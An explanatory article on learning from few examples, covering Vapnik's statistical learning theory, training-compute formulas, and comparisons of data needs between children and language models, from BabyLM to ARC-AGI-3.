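# Learning from few examples: Vapnik's theory, human learning and the need for computing power

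## What does it mean to learn from few examples?

Learning from few examples means picking up a new concept or task after seeing only a handful of instances. People do it constantly. In *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017), the psychologists Smith and Slone explain that a two-year-old who hears the word "tractor" while looking at a green one in a field will from then on recognise red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers, but will not call a truck a tractor. Adults who see a character from an unfamiliar alphabet once can usually recognise it when somebody else has drawn it.

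Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs work out rules from data instead of following a programmer's rules, has mostly relied on far more examples. Its standard exercise in reading handwriting is MNIST, a collection of images of the digits 0 to 9 with 60,000 images to learn from, 6,000 for each digit. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a long paper on what AI could take from cognitive science, collects results on this task. Comparing each new image with the most similar stored ones gives about 5% errors. The best neural networks get down to 0.2%, very close to human performance, but they need thousands of images per digit to get there. The comparison with people is loose, because a person has spent years looking at shapes and the network starts with nothing. How much that head start explains is a large part of the subject.

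The contrast raises two questions. Why do some learners need so little data, and would a machine that needed less data also need less computing power? The answer to the second depends on both the number of examples and the work done on each, which can rise when there are fewer examples.

### The basic terms

A training example is one item from which a learner learns, such as an image of a handwritten 7. Its label is the right answer that comes with it, here "7". The mathematicians Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the usual formal statement for the simplest case, where there are only two labels, −1 and +1. The learner receives ℓ pairs of examples and labels,

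(x₁, y₁), …, (x_ℓ, y_ℓ),

all drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution P(x, y), which the learner does not know. It also has an admissible set of functions f(x, α), meaning all the rules from which it may choose, with one rule for each value of α. Its task is to choose the rule with the smallest risk:

R(α) = ½ ∫ |y − f(x, α)| dP(x, y)

The difference |y − f(x, α)| is 0 where the rule is right and 2 where it is wrong, so R(α) is the probability of a wrong answer on a new case. The learner cannot calculate R(α) because P is unknown. It can only estimate R(α) by counting its mistakes on the examples it has, and that estimate may be poor.

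Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A program that stored all 60,000 MNIST training images with their labels would make no mistakes on those images but could still fail to classify a new one. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The level has to be part of the definition because one learner may do better than another after ten examples and worse after ten thousand.

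A model is what training produces, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into three tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. The text already contains the right answers, so developers can use enormous amounts of it without anyone having to write labels.

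This first, broad stage of training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters again by training it further for a narrower use, such as customer service. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train or run a model.

### Three quantities called "samples"

Researchers use the word "sample" for labelled examples of a new task, for all the data a learner has ever received, and for interactions with an environment. A learner may need few samples in one sense but many in another, so calling it "sample-efficient" without specifying the sense is not very informative.

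Most people take "few examples" to mean few examples of the new task. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a review of work on a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, uses the term one-shot learning for learning a concept from a single example. In its classification test, a person or program sees one image of a new character and has to find another drawing of that character among others from the same alphabet. Infants can pass simpler tests of the same kind. In the experiments of *Eleven-Month-Olds Link Sound Properties With Animal Categories*, infants familiar with one member of an animal category and its sound extended the sound to other members, including ones that looked rather different.

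The ability is still limited at that age, though. *The Limits of Infants' Early Word Learning* describes ten-month-olds who could attach two new words to two objects after a brief session but mostly failed to extend the words to other objects of the same kind. Smith and Slone trace the two-year-old's skill with tractors to a habit of extending names by shape, which children learn as they slowly acquire their first object names, making many errors along the way. By some estimates, this takes between 50 and 150 names. So the child needs only one example of a tractor, but has already learned from many examples of other things, such as cups, dogs and shoes.

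When a learner learns from interactions, its examples depend on what it chooses to try. It acts, sees what happens, and adjusts. This is reinforcement learning, in which the feedback is a reward, such as points in a game. DQN, a well-known example, learned 49 Atari video games and reached human level or better on 29 of them. According to *The Omniglot challenge*, a person picks up a new Atari game in minutes, while machines took hundreds of hours of play.

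Language models now go through reinforcement learning too, where an example could mean either a task or a single attempt at it. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Counting attempts instead of tasks therefore gives hundreds to thousands of times as many examples for the same training run. The model uses compute to generate each attempt, so the developer is in effect turning computation into data.

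The language model Chinchilla shows how much the counts can differ for a single learner. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the model and reports its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For each subject, the model was given only five examples in its prompt before it answered new questions. Its parameters did not change, so the examples could affect its answers only through the prompt. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, 34.5% for the average human rater and about 90% for human experts.

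But Chinchilla had already processed 1.4 trillion tokens of text in pretraining, several thousand times the 200 million or so that Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. It most likely learned high-school chemistry from that text, and learned only what kind of answer to give from the five questions.

Whether to count only the examples of the new task or also those used in pretraining depends on who is asking. A hospital with forty labelled scans of a rare disease cares about examples of the new task, and may be happy to start from a model that someone else pretrained at great expense. Whoever pays for the pretraining cares about the total.

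### Three quantities called "compute"

"Computing power" can also mean three different things. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Compute per example is the part of that total used on each item of data. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses to answer questions. A method could reduce any one of these while leaving the others unchanged or increasing them.

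For language models a short formula connects them. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training, then training compute is approximately

C = 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To predict the next token, the model passes the text forward through its layers. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, another 4N, because the program has to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Training therefore takes 6N operations per token, while using the trained model takes 2N because it needs only the forward pass.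 *CWM* (2025), a paper on a more recent model for writing code, derives the 6 in the same way.

Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² operations

These proportions are realistic. The Chinchilla researchers found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results for a fixed training budget, and their table pairs 10 billion parameters with 205 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss (the model's prediction error) within a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may have reason to train a smaller model for longer, since each answer then takes less computing power.

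GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³. The European Union's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of 10²³ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The figure for the model in the worked example is about an eighth of that threshold.

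The formula is approximate. Among other things, it omits attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. According to the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted computation as a share of 6N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Chinchilla's width is 8,192, so the omission is about 2% for a passage of 2,000 tokens, but it would reach 100% at around 98,000 tokens. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token (a design called mixture of experts), and for those N should count only the parameters used.

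D counts the tokens a model processes, including repeats. A model that goes over the same text ten times therefore needs only a tenth as much text as one that processes the same number of tokens without repeats, but it uses just as much compute.

The formula also shows why less data need not mean less compute, because data is only one of two factors. Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion. Gopher learned from less than a quarter as much text, but its training took about the same compute because each token took four times as much compute to process. Gopher also did worse on the MMLU exam, scoring 60.0%.

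Because Gopher is larger, it also needs about four times as many operations as Chinchilla for every token it reads or writes after training. A model takes 2N operations per token in use and 6N in training, so its total operations in use exceed those in training once it has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the model in the worked example, that is 600 billion tokens, which a popular service could process quickly. Patel makes the related point that developers can spread the financial cost of training over billions of sessions, so a very wasteful way of learning may still be profitable.

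### Vapnik's question

Much of the theory of how many examples a learner needs goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, born in 1936, who began working with Alexey Chervonenkis at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow in 1962. Gammerman and Vovk recount in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (2015) that their first problem was about teaching. They wanted to know how few labelled examples a teacher who knows which of N possible rules is right can show before only that rule fits. They hoped for something like log N, found cases that require N − 1, regarded this as a failure and turned to statistics. There they developed VC theory, named after the two of them, which relates the number of examples a learner needs to the richness of the set of functions it can choose from. According to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, he moved to the United States in 1990. At AT&T Bell Laboratories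 he developed the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. In 2015 he and Izmailov wrote that the general theory "appeared to be completed", but that it had not explained why people who study a subject seem to need far fewer examples than any machine does.

They answered that the human student has a teacher who explains things, while in the classical theory the teacher only supplies labels. Vapnik also turned the question into a challenge on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vladimir Vapnik* episode, where he returned to digit recognition and argued that beating the records with 100 or 200 times fewer examples would require intelligence. On MNIST, that would mean learning from 300 to 600 images, or 30 to 60 of each digit.

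## How much less data do people need than machines?

Vapnik's challenge was to learn digits from 100 or 200 times fewer examples. For language, estimates of how many times more data machines need than people range from tens of thousands to more than a million, and they depend heavily on what one counts.

The usual figure comes from simple multiplication. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18, which makes 210 million words, hence Patel's figure of roughly 200 million tokens. Patel puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap is an illusion, lists figures for some models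 with public weights. Dividing by 200 million gives these ratios:

| Training data assumed | Tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Patel's range | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| A corpus within Patel's range | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| A larger one | 300 trillion | 1,500,000 |

Patel's summary of the gap, "close to a million fold", corresponds to a corpus of about 200 trillion tokens. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, that comes to about a trillion words, a tenth of the smallest corpus in the table.

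None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because people and machines do not end up at the same level. A frontier model's training text covers more medicine, law and programming than anyone could read, and much of the data goes into that breadth. People can also talk long before they are 18. A better comparison would be to train a machine on roughly the words a child hears and test how much it learns.

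### Models with a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13, or on at most 10 million in a harder track. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept both limits for this year's round and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The rules allow ten passes over the data but, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, set no limit on compute.

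*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the leading entries from the first three rounds with related experiments. The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys to the house are lost" and "the keys to the house is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best entry, GPT-BERT from the 2024 round, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. The 2025 winners did not beat it. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled answers of 20 people reach 96%.

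On common grammar, the best small model comes within a few points of an individual adult. It does much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that always moved the first one would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably follow the main-clause rule. Another model, with the design of OpenAI's 2019 system GPT-2, scored 65% on a set of these rare constructions after training on 10 million words. It hardly beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children have adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words.

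The comparison favours the models in one respect, because ten passes over 100 million words give them a billion words of training, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers at first set no limit on passes, arguing that people can return to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. The tests may, however, underrate the models. Researchers disagree about whether the probability a model assigns to a sentence is comparable to a person's judgement that it sounds wrong.

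Language models do not seem to learn more from the kind of speech children hear than from other text. Parents speak to small children in short sentences about things in view, while BabyLM entrants have often trained on encyclopaedias and film subtitles. Yet models trained on 4.3 million words of child-related transcripts scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and other experiments found no consistent advantage for either source. Either the speech around children is no more informative than other text, or children learn something from it that these models miss.

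Press coverage in August 2026 made the gap sound wider. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised interviews from *MIT Technology Review*, including one with the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank. Frank said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". He was summarising the field, not reporting a new experiment. The most detailed experiment at this scale had more mixed results.

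### Eight children and eight models

For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded family life for 12 to 14 hours a day through most of a child's first 1,000 days. For each of eight children, they analysed 6 to 27 million words of surrounding speech and trained a separate model on that child's recordings. One child, called Coral, heard about 10 million words a year. At that rate, a child would hear 180 million words in 18 years, close to Patel's estimate.

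Each model started with random parameters and no list of sounds or words. Its first part learned to sort speech into 512 kinds of sound unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and its second part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers presented the speech in the order the child had heard it. After each simulated day, the model also replayed speech from earlier days, favouring recent ones. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had predicted its sounds with high confidence at least 15 times in different contexts.

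The models learned between 36 and 38 of the 39 English speech sounds, mostly within 12 to 15 simulated months. The researchers compared the models' vocabulary growth with the parents' monthly reports on a standard list of 649 words. Model and child reached the same milestones, from 10% to 90% of the list, an average of 22 days apart. With only 30% of Coral's daily speech, the model learned 80 words from the list in two years, and with 10% it learned none.

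The match between the model and children is weaker than it sounds, although the model appears to learn first words from about as little data as a child. Raviv and colleagues chose several settings separately for each child, using that child's own vocabulary curve. For instance, they timed the word-learning stage by the age at which the child knew about half the list, so some of the agreement in timing was built in. The steepness of the curves matched less well. The measures of "knowing" a word also differed, since parents reported whether a child understood "ball", while the model only had to predict how the word sounds. The speech was also cleaner than in real life, because the researchers had a program read the transcripts aloud without background noise.

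The models also needed about 25 to 30 passes over each day's speech, including replays, and learned almost nothing from a single pass. At 25 passes, 20 million words of speech become 500 million words of training. The researchers compare this repetition to the replay of memories during sleep, which neuroscientists have documented, but nobody has shown that infants replay speech on anything like this scale. The experiment therefore shows that the speech in a home contains enough information for learning the sounds of English and the forms of many words. It did not test grammar, where BabyLM models fall furthest behind.

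### Driving

Patel's other favourite comparison is driving. A teenager can learn in about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. These distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's, respectively.

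The teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, but Patel argues that even if all of that counts as training, people still need 1,000 to 10,000 times less data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 330 million hours, some 3,600 times as many, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's miles took under 7 million hours, about 70 times as many, which is well below it, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

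Mileage is a crude measure of training data. A fleet drives mostly to carry passengers, and much of what it records on an empty motorway is of little use for training. The essay adds that the driving program has to fit on a computer in the car. A small model generally needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses.

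The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's mileage. He proposed instead that a general learning program get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no known program could drive after this training, because otherwise somebody would have used this far easier method to build self-driving cars. The essay's author disagreed that it would be easier, and estimated a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even by that optimistic estimate, the machine would spend far more time driving than a teenager does when learning.

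### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 test, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures efficiency more directly. It consists of small interactive environments, much like simple video games, that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is.

The score takes into account how many actions a system needs compared with people. Each action is a sample, as in reinforcement learning. A system that wins after trying every button in every position therefore scores worse than one that works out the rule as quickly as a person. A system can compute for a long time before each move without adding to its count of actions.

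The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Quoting ARC Prize, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both runs, so part of its shortfall on the standard setup came from the software it played through.

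In eight months, then, people's advantage in learning from few trials largely disappeared on one of the tests that had shown it most clearly. The count covers only the test itself, so it leaves out the model's pretraining on trillions of tokens and any practice on similar games, as well as a human player's years of looking at things and playing with them. The result shows that a heavily trained model can now explore a small new world about as efficiently as a person.

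### Does what children see make up the difference?

All the word counts leave out most of what reaches a child. Children look, touch and move while they listen, and if what they sense this way counts as data, the child may have a larger training set than the machine.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in 2024 with an estimate for a four-year-old. He assumed 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves, 10 bytes per second on each, and 16,000 waking hours:

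2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He assumed a language model receives 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child has received 57 times as much data as the model.

The LessWrong essay corrects the estimate using work by Koch and colleagues (2006), who measured signals from the retinas of guinea pigs and scaled them up to people. They estimated about 10 bits per second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The essay also counts the two eyes as 1.2, because they see nearly the same scene. Together the corrections cut the visual data by a factor of about 13, which reduces LeCun's 57 to a little over 4.

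Text corpora have grown too. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old has received 300 terabytes of visual data, about four times the 80 terabytes in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The factor is 15 if one measures the text after ideal compression instead of by its size in storage. But the essay does not compress the visual data to the same degree, and much of what a child sees while looking at the same kitchen for an hour is repetition.

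Patel also includes sensory data, but he puts a person's total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still far below a frontier corpus. At 4 bits per token, the essay's visual data would equal 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times Patel's estimate. The estimates differ because there is no agreed rate for converting sight into tokens, and whether a person or a model has had more data depends on the rate chosen.

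People who lack a sense provide a better argument against relying on the volume of sensory data. Byrnes points out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, which would leave a deafblind person with a tiny fraction of the usual amount. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still develop full general intelligence.

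Byrnes says he did not check his 99%, and the essay implies a much lower figure for vision, about half, by suggesting that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the total. A blind child would then still receive a lot of data. But losing half of the signal has no visible effect on general intelligence, which is hard to explain if the quantity of sensory data makes people quick learners. Some sensory experience may still be necessary, since a blind child handles objects and moves among people, unlike a language model trained only on text.

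Researchers can also test this by training models on what children see. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024) describes a model that learned from dozens of hours of video from a camera on one baby's head. It matched words to the correct picture out of four 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so such video contains usable information about what words mean. But at present, adding a child's view of the world does not give a machine a child's sample efficiency. Entrants to the BabyLM challenge have struggled to combine vision and language in a data-efficient way, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, conclude that children, from limited input, connect words with what they see better than the best current models do. In everyday video, people often talk about things that are out of view, and models trained on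 neatly matched pictures and captions perform poorly when this happens.

### What a trained model needs for a new skill

The million-fold ratio is therefore weak evidence of how well people and machines learn, since it compares different levels of knowledge and leaves out what people take in through their senses. The shortfall in grammar is better evidence because the BabyLM models were trained on at least as many words as a five-year-old has heard. But the models were trained from scratch, while a child starts with whatever evolution has provided.

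Patel's strongest argument avoids that problem by starting after pretraining. If trillions of tokens merely bring a model to the point where evolution and childhood leave a person, the two should need similar amounts of data to learn something new from then on, but Patel says they do not. An educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, such as polishing a document or drafting a securities filing. The experts write example solutions, explain their reasoning and write criteria for grading the model's attempts. The data industry earns billions of dollars a year by supplying this material. A person learns to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended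 work.

However, the gap between people and models can be small when a task fits into a prompt or a short game. The LessWrong essay notes that today's models can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and the ARC-AGI-3 results also support this. The gap is much larger when a skill takes long practice and the developer has to change the model's parameters to teach it.

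It is hard to say how much more data machines need than people. Companies may pay for hundreds of experts because they want a product that works for every customer, so what they buy doesn't measure what a model needs. A person who has just learned a programming language wouldn't be that reliable either. To measure the difference properly, researchers would teach one unfamiliar skill to a pretrained model and an educated adult, bring both to the same standard, and count the examples each used.

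## What sets the number of examples a learner needs?

In Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory, a learner needs more examples when it can choose from a wider range of rules. The learner aims to find the rule in that range with the lowest risk, which is the chance of a wrong answer on a new case.

The learner can calculate only a rule's empirical risk, the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong. Choosing the rule with the smallest empirical risk is called empirical risk minimisation, and it can go badly wrong. Suppose 1,024 rules guess at random and the learner tests them on ten examples. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. The learner would pick that rule for its perfect record, but the rule would be wrong on half of all new cases.

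The training error of one rule fixed in advance is a fair estimate of its risk, just as an opinion poll is a fair estimate of public opinion. The estimate can be misleading if the learner picks the rule after seeing the results. To guard against this, the learner needs the training error to be close to the risk for every admissible rule at once, a condition called uniform convergence.

If a learner must choose among N rules, one of which is perfect, about (ln N + ln 1/δ)/ε examples are enough, where ε is the error the learner will tolerate and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. For 1% error and a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, this gives about 1,000 examples for 1,024 rules and only 1,700 for a million. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had hoped for this logarithmic growth in their teaching problem. It occurs here because the learner may accept a rule that is nearly right.

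### VC dimension

Most useful sets contain infinitely many rules, so log N is no help. The number of examples needed depends instead on how many different labellings the rules can produce on a given number of points. The VC dimension, h, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

A straight line in a plane can label the points on one side + and those on the other side −. Three points that do not lie on one line have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them. For any four points, there is at least one labelling that no line can produce. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from all three. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore 3.

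Above that number, the share of possible labellings that lines can produce falls quickly. Lines can produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 382 of the roughly one million labellings of 20. So if a line correctly separates 20 labelled points, it is unlikely to have done so by luck.

The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, repeat an example from Vapnik, the family of curves sin(αx). It has a single parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points. The reverse also happens. Vapnik, in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a limit for linear rules with n inputs, scaled so that no example has length above 1:

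h ≤ min(C, n) + 1

C limits the squared length of the rule's weight vector, so a small C requires a wide gap between the two classes. With a million inputs and C = 10, the VC dimension is at most 11. Support vector machines use this limit to keep the VC dimension low.

The central theorem is that a learner can find a nearly best rule for every possible distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. To see why learning can fail when it is infinite, suppose the rules can label 2,000 points in every possible way, and someone labels the points by tossing a coin. One of the rules fits all the labels. But a learner that has seen 1,000 examples has no information about the labels of the remaining 1,000 or more points, so it will get about half of those wrong, for an overall error of around 25% or more. If the VC dimension is infinite, the same construction works for any number of examples.

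### Two rates of learning

When h is finite, the number of examples depends on whether some admissible rule is perfect. Write n for the number of examples (ℓ in Vapnik's notation). The excess error is the difference between the risk of the chosen rule and that of the best admissible rule. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it shrinks like h/n if some rule fits perfectly and like √(h/n) if none does. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states the same rates as sample sizes, h/ε and h/ε². For straight lines in a plane and an excess error of 1%:

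- with a perfect rule, 3/0.01 = 300 examples
- without one, 3/0.01² = 30,000 examples

A learner needs fewer examples if it knows that a perfect rule exists, because one mistake is then enough to reject a candidate. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 examples without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, the learner has to tell it apart from one that is wrong 21% of the time, which is like measuring a one-point lead in a poll. Vapnik's later work on teachers builds on this contrast, since an ideal teacher could turn the slow rate into the fast one.

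Between the extremes, the excess error depends on L*, the error of the best admissible rule. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives the first method to achieve the best possible rate, √(L*h/n) + h/n, for every L*. The first term falls to 1% at 6,000 examples if the best line is wrong 20% of the time, and at 300 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

The slow rate can also occur without random errors in the labels, when they follow a fixed rule outside the admissible set. For instance, a detailed scan may determine whether a patient has an abnormality, even if no admissible rule captures the relationship. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers this case. When there is no limit to how many points two admissible rules can disagree on, as with straight lines, the worst case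 still requires a number of examples that grows with 1/ε².

These rates describe how the number of examples grows, but they are poor guides to the actual number. *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) gives a classical bound in full. For h = 3, 1% excess error and 95% confidence, it requires about 18 million examples, while the rate alone suggests 30,000. The constant in the new optimal bound is 200 million. Such bounds have to hold for the worst possible distribution, and practical problems are usually much easier. The theory also leaves out the computing power needed to find the best rule, which can be very large.

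### Choosing how large a set to allow

A small set of rules needs few examples but may not contain a good rule. Vapnik's answer is structural risk minimisation. The learner arranges its rules in nested sets of increasing VC dimension and finds the rule with the fewest training errors in each. It then compares them using an upper bound on the risk:

R ≤ R_emp + √(e² + 4e·R_emp)

R_emp is the training error and e is of order h/n. The formula contains both rates, because the penalty is just e when the training error is zero and grows like √e otherwise. Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples and three nested sets, with the made-up training errors below, and takes e to be exactly h/n:

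| VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 4% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 300 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The learner should choose the rule from the middle set, even though the largest set contains one that makes no training errors. With 100,000 examples, the penalty for the largest set would fall to 0.3%, and if one of its rules still fitted the data perfectly, the learner should choose that rule instead. With few examples, the learner has to use a small set, which may not contain a good rule.

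### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that even a clever learner cannot do without that hope. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is therefore wrong half the time, so expecting a run of tasty mornings to continue works no better than expecting it to end.

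Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. But his average gives every possible history equal weight, which means assuming that a fair coin toss decides what happens each morning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

Real data have more structure than random sequences. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the labels in real datasets compress well, even after counting the size of the program that compresses them. By contrast, at most one random sequence in about 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. The researchers also converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images. Networks designed for photographs learned from these images well enough for the researchers to prove that the networks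 would generalise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a preference for simple patterns is enough for every problem of interest.

A preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world, though a broad one. In Vapnik's theory, this assumption is made by choosing the set of admissible rules. The theory guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in that set, so it does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels are coin tosses, both the best straight line and the learner are wrong half the time. Any learner that succeeds with little data does so partly because its prior suits the problem, whether someone built that prior in or the learner acquired it from earlier data.

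Bayesian statistics expresses a prior as probabilities, so we can calculate how many examples it saves. Suppose again that there are 1,024 possible rules, that one of them is right, and that each example eliminates half of the remaining wrong ones. A learner that starts by giving every rule the same probability needs 13 examples to be 89% sure of the right one. A learner that starts by giving the right rule a probability of one half, and divides the rest among the others, needs only three.

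The good prior thus reduces the number of examples the learner needs by ten, while a bad prior increases it. If the learner starts by giving the right rule a one-in-a-million chance, it needs 23 examples, and if it gives the rule no chance at all, no amount of data will help.

### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks need far fewer examples than VC theory suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. They trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images, without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. The network fitted them perfectly and classified 86% of new images correctly.

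Then they replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still fitted all 50,000 images, but it labelled 9.8% of new ones correctly, about the same as guessing. Training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned over a million random labels with 95% accuracy.

The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same network and the same number of examples, but the gap between training error and test error was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. The VC dimension depends only on the set of functions, so it cannot explain the difference. A set that can match 50,000 random labels presumably has a VC dimension of about 50,000 or more, which makes h/n at least about 1 and the bound useless. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a simple two-layer network can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each if it has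 2n + d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

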